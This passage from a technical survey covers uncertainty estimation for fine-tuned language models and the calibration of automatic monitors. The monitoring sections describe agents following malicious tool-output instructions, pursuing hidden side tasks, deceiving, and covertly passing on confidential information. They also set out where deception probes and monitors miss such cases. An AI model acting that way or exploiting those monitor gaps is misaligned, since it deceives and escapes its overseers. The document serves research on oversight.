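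|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whitened singular vectors | 83.4% | 0.546 | 0.514 | 13.0% | 8.9% |
| Singular vectors | 82.0% | 0.572 | 0.531 | 13.3% | 7.4% |
| Cosine waves | 40.7% | 1.242 | 1.245 | 7.4% | 7.7% |
| Random | 40.4% | 1.275 | 1.282 | 11.7% | 13.5% |

For accuracy and NLL, the projection matters far more than the covariance. Replacing singular vectors with random directions raises the NLL by about 0.7, while the choice of covariance changes it by at most 0.04. But most of this difference has little to do with uncertainty. In the two poor subspaces, fine-tuning could not find a good model at all, and no posterior around a bad solution can make up for that. (Giving all four answers equal probability has an NLL of 1.386.)

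With singular vectors, switching from the diagonal to the Kronecker covariance nearly halves the ECE. The cosine subspace has about the same ECE as the best combination, despite having half the accuracy. So the projection largely determines accuracy, and once it is good enough, the covariance model clearly affects calibration in this example. But Dubovik and colleagues found no consistent pattern in the ECE across ranks and covariance types for this model.

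### Calibration with fewer parameters

For their main comparison, Dubovik and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, an older and much smaller language model, on four language tasks, including CoLA, in which the model judges whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable. LoRA-XS is the deterministic version of their method, with a single value for $R$, and LoRA-SWAG applies SWAG to all entries of an ordinary adapter. For the Bayesian methods, the parameter count covers the numbers needed to fit the posterior.

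| Method on CoLA | Parameters | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 8 | 0.8 million | 87.0% | 12.5% | 0.933 |
| LoRA-XS, rank 25 | 0.06 million | 86.9% | 9.9% | 0.465 |
| LoRA-SWAG, rank 8 | 9.4 million | 87.4% | 3.7% | 0.351 |
| Projected subspace with SWAG, rank 25 | 0.7 million | 86.9% | 4.9% | 0.378 |
| Projected subspace with Laplace, rank 25 | 0.2 million | 86.3% | 3.8% | 0.356 |

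Across the four tasks, the reported calibration is similar to or better than LoRA-SWAG's, with typically 5 to 15 times fewer parameters. On CoLA, shrinking the subspace halves LoRA's NLL even with deterministic weights. Adding the posterior lowers the NLL by about another 0.1 and accounts for most of the drop in ECE. The comparison has no temperature-scaled baseline, so part of the ECE drop may come from a general reduction in confidence.

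The subspace posteriors also need less detail about correlations between parameters. With SWAG on an ordinary rank-2 adapter, a diagonal covariance had an NLL of 0.675 on CoLA, and adding a rank-5 correlated part cut this to 0.362. In the rank-16 subspace, the same change only lowered the NLL from 0.396 to 0.354. One likely reason is that the factors of an ordinary adapter are redundant. For any invertible matrix $M$, the pairs $(B,A)$ and $(BM,M^{-1}A)$ give the same update, so many entries of $A$ and $B$ can change together without affecting the predictions. A diagonal posterior cannot represent such joint changes. In the subspace adapter $ARB$, $A$ and $B$ are fixed, so different matrices $R$ always give different updates if $A$ and $B$ have full rank.

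On LLaMA2-7B, the smaller posteriors reduced the ECE about as much as Laplace-LoRA but were less accurate. On ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, Laplace-LoRA used 11.1 million parameters and had an accuracy of 65.3%, an ECE of 7.4% and an NLL of 0.88. The Laplace posterior in a rank-32 subspace used 0.6 million parameters and had a lower ECE, 6.0%. But its accuracy was only 53.6% and its NLL was 1.09, so its probabilities were less useful overall. The inference method still matters in a good subspace, since SWAG in a rank-64 subspace left the ECE at 20.5%, compared with 7.9% for Laplace at the same rank.

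### Detecting unfamiliar text

Dubovik and colleagues also tested whether uncertainty separates familiar from unfamiliar text. They gave the CoLA-trained models sentences from two other tasks, MRPC (pairs of possible paraphrases) and SST-2 (excerpts from film reviews), and scored each sentence by its total entropy or by the epistemic part alone.

| Method and score | AUROC, MRPC | AUROC, SST-2 | Mean entropy, SST-2 |
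|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, total | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| LoRA-XS, total | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.23 |
| LoRA-SWAG, total | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Projected subspace with SWAG, total | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| LoRA-SWAG, epistemic | 0.43 | 0.45 | – |
| Projected subspace with SWAG, epistemic | 0.58 | 0.64 | – |

The results do not show a consistent benefit from the posterior. In the projected subspace, it raised the AUROC slightly on MRPC but lowered it from 0.84 to 0.74 on SST-2. With ordinary adapters, it lowered the AUROC to below 0.5 on both datasets, so unfamiliar sentences tended to get lower uncertainty than familiar ones. For the subspace method, epistemic uncertainty, which should respond to unfamiliar inputs, detected them less well than total uncertainty did.

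High entropy on unfamiliar text is also weak evidence that a model's entropy can separate it from familiar text. LoRA-SWAG had the highest mean entropy on the film reviews but the worst AUROC, because its entropy was also high on the familiar CoLA sentences. Plain LoRA had very low entropy on both, yet the small differences in its entropy separated them better.

### The Bayesian Adaptation Gym

Each of these methods was published with its own comparisons. Most followed the original Laplace-LoRA paper's protocol of fine-tuning a model of about 7 billion weights on multiple-choice questions and reporting accuracy, ECE and NLL. Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues built the *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* to run the methods under the same conditions. It includes Laplace-LoRA, BLoB, ScalaBL and TFB, but not Bayesian-LoRA or the projected subspaces. It also includes ensembles of ten adapters and Monte Carlo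 dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the adapter during both training and prediction.

The benchmark used Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights for text, and versions with 2 to 8 billion weights for questions about images. Every method adapted the same layers at rank 8, and the results are averages over four random seeds. Several of the benchmark's authors also developed ScalaBL, so it is not fully independent, although many of its findings are unfavorable to Bayesian methods.

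Their main criticism of the old protocol is that the tests have little "headroom", meaning that fine-tuning barely improves on the pretrained model. Qwen3-8B answers about 91% of ARC-Challenge questions correctly before and after fine-tuning. In such cases, they argue, Bayesian adaptation mostly recalibrates a model that was already accurate, and takes a lot of compute to do it. They therefore added tasks on which fine-tuning helps a lot. In one, the model has to work out the output of a logic circuit, and fine-tuning raised accuracy from 38.7% to 84.2%.

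### Temperature scaling on the usual tests

Temperature scaling does nearly as well as Bayesian adapters on the usual tests, as would be expected if most of their benefit is recalibration. On OpenBookQA, another set of science questions, ordinary fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B gave an NLL of 0.350 and an ECE of 5.6%. Temperature scaling lowered these to 0.221 and 3.3%, BLoB to 0.217 and 3.3%, and ScalaBL to 0.210 and 2.6%. The test set has only 500 questions, so the differences between these three methods are too small to rank them.

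A large percentage reduction in ECE, such as the claimed 84%, mainly shows how overconfident the fine-tuned model was. On MathVerse, a set of mathematics problems with diagrams, the temperature scaling baseline cut the ECE of the image model with 2 billion weights by 87%, from 57.1% to 7.7%, and its NLL by 82%.

Bayesian methods did have an advantage with the smallest text model. On ARC-Challenge, BLoB gave the 0.6-billion-weight model an NLL of 0.902 and an ECE of 4.5%, compared with 1.060 and 8.4% for temperature scaling. BLoB was also three percentage points more accurate, since it changes how the adapter trains as well as the confidence of its predictions.

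Laplace-LoRA was sometimes badly underconfident. With the 14-billion-weight model on ARC-Easy, its accuracy was 97.2% and its ECE was 40.8%. Confidence cannot exceed 100%, so overconfidence can account for at most 2.8 points of that ECE, and nearly all of it came from underconfidence. Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues copied each method's settings from its original implementation, and settings chosen for older models may not suit the ones they tested.

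Temperature scaling is also faster to use because it needs only one pass through the model per question, while the methods that sample adapters need ten. The sampling methods use no more memory than ordinary LoRA if the passes run one after another, but Laplace-LoRA's memory use grows steeply with model size.

### The effect of more training data

Winogrande has nested training sets of different sizes, so Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues could vary the amount of data while keeping the task the same. The table gives the NLL of Qwen3-8B, with the ECE in brackets.

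| Method | 160 questions | 640 | 2,558 | 10,234 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 3.030 (26.4%) | 2.614 (22.7%) | 1.415 (17.0%) | 0.362 (5.3%) |
| Temperature scaling | 0.636 (13.2%) | 0.583 (12.6%) | 0.516 (10.3%) | 0.369 (5.8%) |
| Ensemble of ten | 2.540 (25.2%) | 1.803 (19.8%) | 0.738 (11.9%) | 0.358 (5.2%) |
| Laplace-LoRA | 0.652 (17.7%) | 0.605 (18.9%) | 0.466 (9.9%) | 0.338 (2.3%) |
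| BLoB | 0.722 (12.6%) | 0.613 (10.8%) | 0.439 (6.6%) | 0.356 (3.5%) |
| ScalaBL | 0.803 (15.2%) | 0.648 (12.5%) | 0.438 (4.1%) | 0.390 (2.3%) |
| TFB | 2.060 (23.1%) | 1.867 (19.9%) | 0.993 (14.0%) | 0.361 (4.1%) |

With 160 training questions, the best Bayesian methods cut the NLL of ordinary LoRA by more than two nats. With 10,234, the NLLs are nearly equal and ScalaBL's is slightly worse than ordinary LoRA's, although some gains in ECE remain. A posterior narrows as data accumulate, so the average should approach a single model. But the number of passes over the data also fell from 125 to two. Part of the Bayesian advantage on the small sets could therefore be protection against overtraining, and training ordinary LoRA for fewer passes might also have made it less overconfident. TFB and the ensemble, which start from adapters that have already overfitted, helped least on the small sets.

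Temperature scaling has the lowest NLL in the first two columns, but the comparison favours it. Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues fitted the temperature on 30,164 held-out questions, while the smallest training set has only 160. Anyone with 30,164 labelled questions would train on most of them. With only 160, they would have to set some aside to fit the temperature, whereas BLoB can train on all of them. Fitting a single number doesn't require 30,000 labels, so temperature scaling might still work well with a few dozen, but this experiment did not test that.

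A model can also have a low ECE without having learned anything. With the 0.6-billion-weight model and 640 questions, BLoB's ECE was 1.6%, compared with 40.1% for ordinary LoRA. However, BLoB's accuracy was 50.1% and its NLL was 0.694, which is what a model gets by ignoring the question and giving each answer a probability of 50%. Ordinary LoRA was badly overconfident but did learn something, with an accuracy of 57.4%.

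### Shifted questions and noisy images

Neither temperature scaling nor BLoB stays calibrated when the test questions are of a different kind from the training questions. Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues trained the 0.6-billion-weight model on OpenBookQA and tested it on physics questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions. ECE rose from 5.6% to 19.3% with temperature scaling and from 5.2% to 16.1% with BLoB. Both had NLLs close to 1.386, the value for giving four answers equal probability. Ordinary LoRA did much worse, with an ECE of 37.9% and an NLL of 1.979.

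They also added noise to the radiology images in SLAKE, a set of medical questions. Accuracy and NLL got much worse for every method. On the questions the model got wrong under the heaviest noise, the Bayesian adapters had much higher entropy than ordinary LoRA, as hoped. Temperature scaling was again competitive. But it raises the entropy of every uncertain-looking prediction whether or not the image is noisy, so high entropy on these questions doesn't show that a method detects the noise. A better test would check whether uncertainty rises more on noisy images than on clean ones.

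### Choosing which examples to label

Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues see the clearest case for Bayesian adapters in active learning, which uses the model's uncertainty to choose which examples people should label next. In their task, the model is given a graph and must choose which of four formulas produced it. Training starts with ten random examples. In each round, they train a new adapter, score 1,000 unlabelled examples, and add the ten highest-scoring ones, with their labels, to the training set.

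For the Bayesian methods, the score is the epistemic part of the uncertainty, which is higher for examples on which the sampled adapters disagree. A label for such an example would show which adapters are right. For the single-adapter methods, the score is the ordinary entropy.

In active learning, every Bayesian method except Laplace-LoRA had a lower NLL than the single-adapter methods. ScalaBL did especially well, followed by the ensemble and TFB, while BLoB was only about as good as Monte Carlo dropout. This order differs from the one on the usual tests, so a method's calibration on those tests is a poor predictor of its value in active learning.

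The methods differ both in how they choose examples and in how well they learn from a few dozen of them. The second difference alone could explain ScalaBL's lower NLL, and Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues suggest that its small subspace acts as a useful regulariser. Training each method on the same randomly chosen examples would separate the two effects. Dubovik and colleagues found that Bayesian methods had no accuracy advantage when they cut the training data for RoBERTa, which suggests that with scarce data these methods mainly improve the predicted probabilities.

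Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues advise anyone who mainly wants a calibrated classifier to collect a validation set and fit a temperature. They recommend Bayesian adapters when the pretrained model contains little information about the task and training examples are scarce.

### Doubt about the pretrained weights

All of these methods compute a posterior conditional on $W_0$. This posterior describes uncertainty about how to adapt the model to the task, assuming that the pretrained weights are right. Every sampled adapter modifies the same $W_0$, so if the pretrained model has learned a false claim about a drug and the fine-tuning data do not bear on it, the sampled models may all give the same wrong answer. The estimated epistemic uncertainty will then be low. An ensemble of adapters has the same limitation, since all its members share $W_0$.

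The adapter posterior also does not show how much variance the pretrained weights would have added to a prediction if they had been treated as random too. More fine-tuning data would narrow the posterior further without making the pretrained weights more reliable.

A model can still be calibrated on average even though the adapter posterior omits uncertainty about the pretrained weights. If the validation questions resemble those in use, a temperature or a wider adapter posterior can lower the overall confidence by the right amount. On MathVerse, where fine-tuning the 8-billion-weight model barely changed its accuracy of about 50%, the ECE was 43.9% with ordinary LoRA, 9.7% with temperature scaling and 6.9% with Laplace-LoRA. However, the adapter posterior cannot be relied on to identify the particular questions on which the pretrained model is mistaken. Representing uncertainty about what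 the pretrained model learned would require a posterior over at least some of its weights, and people who fine-tune an open model usually lack the pretraining data needed to compute one.

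## Using calibrated uncertainty to monitor large models

Companies that run widely used language models use automatic monitors because people cannot read everything the models produce. A monitor gives each case a score, such as the probability that an answer is wrong or that an agent's next action is harmful. Whether the scores need to be calibrated depends on how people decide which scores are high enough to act on.

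### When to raise an alarm

Suppose a false alarm costs $c_{\text{false alarm}}$, a miss costs $c_{\text{miss}}$, and correct decisions cost nothing. If a case is bad with probability $p$, flagging it has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_{\text{false alarm}}$, and letting it through has an expected cost of $p\,c_{\text{miss}}$. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

$$p>\frac{c_{\text{false alarm}}}{c_{\text{false alarm}}+c_{\text{miss}}}.$$

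If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for flagging a case is 0.01. A monitor that reports $p^2$ instead of $p$, the probability that a case is bad, ranks the cases in the same order, but with the same threshold it flags only cases with $p$ above 0.1. It would not flag a case with a 5% chance of being bad. If a false alarm counts as a loss of 1, the expected loss is 4.95 from not flagging that case and 0.95 from flagging it.

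If the scores are calibrated, a fraction $q$ of the cases with score $q$ are bad, so this rule has the lowest expected loss of all rules that use only the score. A monitor with more information could still do better. A monitor that always outputs a base rate of 1 in 10,000 is calibrated, but it never flags anything at a threshold of 0.01.

A team that reviews the 100 highest-scoring cases every day needs only a ranking to choose them. But the team cannot determine from the ranking whether the 101st case was also worth reviewing, or whether the last 50 of the 100 were not.

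### Rare events

Developers often train monitors on data in which half the cases are bad, because a random sample of real traffic would contain too few bad ones. A monitor that is calibrated on balanced data greatly overstates the risk when bad cases are rare. Let $\pi$ be the share of bad cases in the training data, $\pi'$ their share in use, $p$ the monitor's probability and $p'$ the corrected one. By Bayes' theorem,

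$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}.$$

A score of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1. If one case in 10,000 is bad, we divide these odds by 9,999, which gives odds of 0.0099, or a probability of about 1%.

On the logit scale, the correction subtracts 9.2 from every score. Temperature scaling cannot do this, because it divides every logit by the same number, which leaves a probability of 0.5 unchanged.

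The correction assumes that bad and benign cases in use each resemble their counterparts in the training data, and that only their proportions differ. Suppose 0.1% of real traffic is a harmless kind of request that was missing from the training data and always scores 0.9999. The corrected probability for this score is 50%, but a million cases would include 1,000 of these requests and only about 100 bad cases, so at most about 9% of the cases with this score would be bad.

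Small errors in scores near 1 also matter much more after the correction. Balanced scores of 0.99 and 0.999 become 0.0098 and 0.091, so an error of 0.009, which hardly affects the ECE on balanced data, changes the estimated risk by a factor of nine. An error in the base rate matters just as much, and base rates of rare events are hard to measure. If one case in 10,000 is bad, a random sample of 10,000 cases has a 37% chance of containing no bad cases.

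A Bayesian monitor's output depends on whether it averages or corrects the scores first. Suppose two equally plausible models give a case balanced scores of 0.9999 and 0.5. Averaging and then correcting gives 0.0003, while correcting each score and then averaging gives 0.25. If the models agree about how common each kind of input is in the balanced data, 0.0003 is right. Under the model that gives 0.9999, inputs like this one almost never occur in real traffic, so seeing one is strong evidence against that model. Averaging the corrected scores leaves this evidence out.

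### False-alarm budgets

One can also set the threshold without probabilities, using the scores of known benign cases so that only a chosen share of them raises an alarm. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tests how well this works for monitors that read a model's activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes an input.

In one test, an agent built on a 7-billion-weight model encountered malicious instructions in a tool's output, and monitors had to predict whether the agent would carry them out. The agent attempted each task ten times. One monitor had an AUROC of 0.922, but with a threshold chosen to raise alarms on safe attempts in at most 5% of tasks, it caught none of the 38 tasks with an unsafe attempt. For two other monitors, thresholds meant to give 10% false alarms gave 18.7% and 20.0% on the test data. Gao had decided in advance to require at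 least 40 tasks with unsafe attempts, and therefore treats the test as too small to be conclusive.

A monitor can have an AUROC of 0.92 and still catch no bad cases at a 5% false-alarm rate. This happens if every bad case scores higher than 92% of the benign cases but lower than the other 8%, because any threshold that keeps false alarms to 5% is then higher than every bad case's score.

The chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of attempts at a task. If each safe attempt has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm, the chance of at least one in ten independent safe attempts is $1-0.95^{10}$, or about 40%.

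Choosing a strict threshold takes a lot of benign data. The strictest threshold that $m$ independent benign scores can supply is the highest of them. Its true false-alarm rate exceeds $\alpha$ only if all $m$ scores fall outside the top $\alpha$ of the benign distribution, which has probability $(1-\alpha)^m$. To keep this probability below $\delta$ we need

$$m\ge\frac{\log\delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}.$$

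For $\alpha=\delta=0.05$, that is 59 benign cases. Another of Gao's tests had only 23, too few to guarantee even a 10% false-alarm rate at this confidence level, so the procedure set no threshold. Guaranteeing a rate of 1 in 10,000 would require 29,956. The guarantee also assumes that benign cases seen in use come from the same distribution as those used to set the threshold. It covers only benign cases, so the base rate is still needed to work out how many alarms will be real.

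### Withholding and escalating answers

A system that can decline to answer faces a similar decision. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores $-k$ and declining scores 0, it should answer when its probability of being right exceeds $k/(k+1)$. For $k=9$ the threshold is 0.9.

This rule fails when the model is overconfident. The 8-billion-weight model fine-tuned on 160 Winogrande questions had an average confidence of about 98% but was wrong 28% of the time. With a threshold of 0.9, it would answer at least four-fifths of the questions. If it answered all of them, its average score would be $0.717-9\times0.283=-1.83$, far below the 0 it would get by always declining.

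Escalating a question to a person is often better than declining to answer. Suppose an error costs $100 and a review costs $5. If the reviewer is always right, escalation saves money on average when the model's answer has more than a 5% chance of being wrong. If the reviewer is wrong on 10% of these questions, the threshold rises to 15%. Two questions can therefore call for different actions even when the model is equally confident in its answers. A reviewer can correct an error that comes from the model's ignorance, but can't do much about a question whose outcome is random. Separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty would help decide when to escalate, if the separation were reliable.

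The reviewer may itself be a language model. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) fits a linear classifier to the hidden states of a judge, a model that grades answers, to estimate how likely each verdict is to be right. This requires access to the judge's middle layers and a set of cases with known correct verdicts. According to the paper, the classifier may need retraining whenever developers fine-tune the judge. Such a classifier is hard to build for questions where nobody can supply the right verdict, although people often most want a confidence estimate for these questions.

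### Penalising uncertain rewards

Developers use reward models to steer language models towards responses that people prefer. A reward model gives each response a reward $r$, and training fits these rewards to human comparisons by assuming that people prefer response A to response B with probability $1/(1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)})$. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model writes $n$ responses and the system keeps the one with the highest reward.

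Choosing the response with the highest reward tends to pick one that the reward model has overrated. If the rewards were pure noise with a standard deviation of 1, the best of 12,500 responses would have a reward of about 3.9 but only average quality. Training a language model on the rewards for too long causes the same problem. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) shows a response that mostly repeats phrases about ensuring compliance and quality. The reward model used in training gave it 7.1, while a larger reward model used as the standard gave it −0.9.

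They applied Laplace-LoRA, the Laplace approximation for low-rank adapters, to the reward model. Each response then has a mean reward $r$ and a variance $\Lambda$, and they subtracted a penalty for uncertainty before selecting:

$$r-k\sqrt{\Lambda}\qquad\text{or}\qquad r-k\Lambda.$$

For example, with $k=1$ in the first formula, a response with a reward of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5 scores 2.5. It ranks above a response with a reward of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, which scores 2.

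The penalty is essential because, with linearised predictions, the mean reward equals the reward of the ordinary trained model, so selecting by the mean would pick the same responses as that model. Averaging the preference probabilities would not change the choice either, because it moves the probability that A beats B closer to one half but never past it.

An exact posterior with the right prior would need no penalty to maximise expected quality. The choice of response depends only on the training data and the responses, so by the law of iterated expectation the selected response would on average be as good as its posterior mean indicates. Average quality could then not fall as $n$ grew. In the experiment, the standard model's scores for the selected responses eventually fell as $n$ grew, so the mean rewards cannot have been calibrated for them. The penalty is a practical correction for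 this miscalibration, and $k$ has to be tuned.

The language model in the experiment had 1.4 billion weights and the reward model 70 million. Yang and colleagues drew 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and judged the selected ones with the larger reward model, which had also supplied the training labels. They report considerable benefits from both penalties, with perhaps a slight advantage for the variance penalty. An ensemble of reward models also did much better than a single one, and adding the Laplace penalty improved it further. They present the gains only as curves. They say in their conclusion that the benefit extends to reinforcement learning, but their results section covers only best-of-$n$ sampling. They did not test whether the variances matched the size of the errors.

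The partial versions that need the least compute may not be enough here. According to earlier work reviewed by Yang and colleagues, ensembles of low-rank adapters did about as well as ensembles of full reward models in best-of-$n$ sampling, while ensembles of last layers gave only limited improvements. Members of an ensemble can also share mistakes, and measuring their disagreement does not reveal those mistakes.

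Later work places the uncertainty in other parts of the model. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) treats the reward as a random variable and computes its posterior from a few example comparisons supplied with the prompt. It describes work from 2025 that added output layers for aleatoric uncertainty and ensembles for epistemic uncertainty, improving both the reward model's benchmark scores and the language models trained with it.

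### Probes with a posterior

A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's activations to predict, for example, whether the model's answer is true. Most probes are logistic regressions, and they add almost no computation because the model already produces the activations. If the probe's weights have a posterior, the language model and the probe together form a partially Bayesian network in which only the probe's weights are random.

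Wang, Ku and colleagues (2023), in *Gaussian Process Probes (GPP) for Uncertainty-Aware Probing*, built such a probe for concepts with very few labelled examples. The probability that an input belongs to the concept has a $\mathrm{Beta}(\epsilon,\epsilon)$ prior. A small $\epsilon$ puts most of the prior near 0 and 1, which suits concepts with clear boundaries. A positive label on an input changes that input's distribution to $\mathrm{Beta}(\epsilon+s,\epsilon)$, where $s$ is the weight of one observation. A Gaussian process extends this update to other inputs, more strongly to those whose activations point in a similar direction. The approximate posterior has a closed form, so the method needs no sampling or gradients.

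They applied the probe to an image model to estimate the probability that a photograph of a rabbit belonged to a new concept. After one positive example, also a rabbit, the probability was 0.96. Adding a dog as a negative example lowered it to 0.6.

A probability of 0.96 after a single example depends heavily on the prior. With $s=1$, the mean of $\mathrm{Beta}(\epsilon+s,\epsilon)$ is 0.92 for $\epsilon=0.1$ and 0.67 for $\epsilon=1$. Either prior could give calibrated probabilities on average over concepts drawn from that prior. Finding out which prior suits real concepts requires testing the probe on many of them.

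The probe reports two kinds of uncertainty. "Alea" is the average entropy of the label, the aleatoric part of the usual decomposition. "Episteme" is minus the entropy of the distribution over the concept's probability, so it rises as the probe learns more. In one example, the probe gives olives a 57% probability of being fruit, with an episteme of 2.3 and an alea of 0.63. This is the pattern one would want, since people disagree about whether olives are fruit. In another, the probe had seen the invented word "blicket" applied to an olive in a martini glass. It gave an olive on a tree a 91% probability of being a blicket, but with an episteme of only 0.49.

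The second result is less reassuring. Wang and colleagues themselves write that a probe should not produce probabilities near 0 or 1 when its episteme is low. The usual decomposition, which subtracts alea from the total entropy, separates the two cases much less clearly, leaving an epistemic part of about 0.05 nats for the fruit and 0.08 for the blicket. Wang and colleagues report that their measures detected unfamiliar images about as well as established methods did.

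A Bayesian probe can succeed for reasons other than its posterior. *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* (2025) fitted Bayesian linear models to the activations of each layer and combined them to predict whether a language model's answer was correct. The probes had a higher AUROC than the model's top-class probability, but so did versions without a posterior.

### What the probe results of 2026 measure

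The largest recent results concern ranking. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain a statement that the model has reason to believe is false, and tested the probes on agents instructed to pursue a hidden side task. The best probes had AUROCs of 98.7% and 98.0% on two collections of such tasks, compared with 97.7% and 97.6% for the best monitors that read only the agent's actions.

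They also report how many harmful steps each monitor catches at a false-positive rate of 1%. On the largest Qwen model, their best probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of these steps than a large language model reading the transcript. This measure is closer to how one would use a monitor, but they set each threshold on the same benign steps used for testing, so the false-positive rate on new data could be higher. If one step in 10,000 were harmful, even a probe that caught every harmful step at a 1% false-positive rate would raise about 100 false alarms for each real one. Hollinsworth and colleagues say false positives could be an obstacle to realistic use.

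Their results do not include the calibration of the scores. The monitoring score is the difference between the probe's outputs for two possible answers to a question about the agent's conduct, so it is not a probability. Applying the cost rule would first require fitting a mapping from scores to frequencies on data with realistic proportions.

A single mapping may not suit every kind of deception. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested linear probes on ten data sets. The standard probe had a mean AUROC of 0.689, and the best single probe they could select in advance had 0.721. Choosing the best probe for each data set after seeing the results raised the mean to 0.797. On one data set, about lying under pressure, the standard probe's AUROC was 0.374, so honest responses tended to get higher deception scores than deceptive ones. A mapping fitted to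 all ten data sets together could be calibrated on average and still rank responses in the wrong order on this one.

*Confidence Without Cause* (2026) measures the calibration of a monitor that reads a language model's hidden states and predicts whether the model's answers to a family of physics problems are sensitive to shortcuts. The monitor had an ECE of 0.093 over 135 families in ten bins, and a baseline that used no activations had an ECE of 0.106. Neither figure is very informative with so few families. If the families were spread evenly over the bins and both outcomes were about equally likely, a perfectly calibrated monitor would have an ECE of about 0.1 by chance.

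*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) extends the question to activation oracles, language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

*ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) avoids bins by constructing cases with known probabilities. A simulation generates all the facts that determine an outcome, and the model being tested reads a memo that reveals only some of them. The exact probability of the outcome given the memo follows from the simulation. In one of the three settings, the memo describes reports by an AI worker, and the model estimates the probability that the worker covertly passed on confidential information. For one such memo, the correct probability is 0.765.

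The score is the KL divergence from the true probability to the reported one, averaged over cases. This is the part of the log loss that a better forecaster could avoid, and a forecaster who always reports the base rate does badly on it. By Pinsker's inequality, a mean divergence of 0.02 nats guarantees that the reported probabilities are off by at most 0.1 on average. Giving one model more labelled examples improved its probabilities in two settings, peer review and credit risk, but hardly changed them in the third, covert transfer. The true probabilities are known only because the cases are artificial, so a good result does not show that a monitor is calibrated on real transcripts.

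### Labels that fit two explanations

A probe can be perfectly calibrated on its test data without anyone knowing what it measures. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates this with a game. The prompt gives a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With an ally, the true bit and the expected answer are the same, so a probe trained only on ally conversations has the same labels whether it is supposed to detect the truth or the expected answer.

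Calibration on new conversations with allies cannot show whether the score predicts the bit or the expected answer, because the two labels agree there too. If the bit is 1 in 90% of the cases with a score of 0.9, so is the expected answer. In conversations with rivals the labels are opposites, so if the score is still calibrated for the expected answer, the bit is 1 in only 10% of the cases with a score of 0.9.

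Jayabahu's experiment used a 9-billion-weight model that was rewarded in training for deceiving rivals and lied to them in every test case. A truth probe trained on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, which means its ranking was almost perfectly reversed. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations. The second probe had about twice as many examples, including labelled conversations with rivals, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of separating the labels. But its result does show that the true bit was still present in the activations, though someone who saw only the first probe's result might have concluded that the model had stopped representing the truth.

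The result went the other way for two other models, whose probes trained on allies had AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969 with rivals. In another test, two probes were perfect on conversations with allies but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same conversations with rivals. All these figures measure ranking, and Jayabahu does not report calibration.

A posterior over the probe's weights would represent some of this ambiguity. Suppose one activation encodes the true bit as 1 or −1, and another encodes the expected answer more strongly, as 3 or −3. Suppose also that each probe weight has a Gaussian prior with variance 1, and that plentiful data from allies fix the logit at 5 for features $(1,3)$. The MAP weights are then 0.5 and 1.5. When the bit is 1 and the listener is a rival, the features are $(1,-3)$ and the logit is −4, so the probe assigns the true value a probability of 0.018.

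The data from allies leave one direction in weight space undetermined, which gives this logit a variance of 3.6. Averaging over the posterior raises the probability from 0.018 to about 0.06. The Bayesian probe is less confident but still gives the wrong answer, because the prior favours relying on the stronger feature. Labelled cases in which the two explanations disagree would show which one is correct.

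### Predicting pairs of answers

Johnson and colleagues estimate how far a model's probabilities are from the true ones without computing a posterior over weights. They collect two independent answers to each question, for instance from two people who label the same image. They train the model to predict the first answer from the question alone, and the second from the question and the first answer. If the model's probabilities already match the true distribution of answers, the first answer doesn't help it predict the second, so if the first answer changes the second prediction, the model was missing something about the question.

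Suppose a model cannot distinguish coins that land heads 90% of the time from equally common coins that land heads 10% of the time. It predicts heads with probability 0.5. The probability of two heads is $\tfrac12(0.81+0.01)=0.41$, so after seeing one head the model should predict another with probability $0.41/0.5=0.82$. For a coin that the model can identify as fair, the prediction would stay at 0.5.

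The change gives an estimate of the error. Write $p(y\mid x)$ for the first prediction and $p(y\mid y,x)$ for the probability of $y$ after seeing $y$ once. If the model is calibrated at predicting pairs, then

$$V(y\mid x)=p(y\mid x)\,\bigl[p(y\mid y,x)-p(y\mid x)\bigr]$$

is the variance of the true probability among the inputs that the model cannot tell apart. For the two kinds of coin it is $0.5\times0.32=0.16$, which is right, since each true probability is 0.4 away from 0.5. By Chebyshev's inequality, the true probability is within $\sqrt{V/0.05}$ of the prediction in at least 95% of such cases. A variance of 0.0001 therefore guarantees an error below about 0.045 in 95% of them.

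The method was tested on CIFAR-10 images, each labelled by more than 50 people, with the share of people choosing each class serving as its true probability. The table compares each method's estimate of its own squared error with the actual squared error, both summed over classes. The harder version has more classes and scrambles the centre of each image. SNGP puts an approximate Gaussian process on a network's last hidden layer, so its posterior covers only the output layer.

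| Method | Estimated error | Actual error | Estimated, harder | Actual, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| SNGP, variance from the posterior | 0.005 | 0.052 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
| SNGP, pair prediction | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |
| Ordinary network, pair prediction | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |

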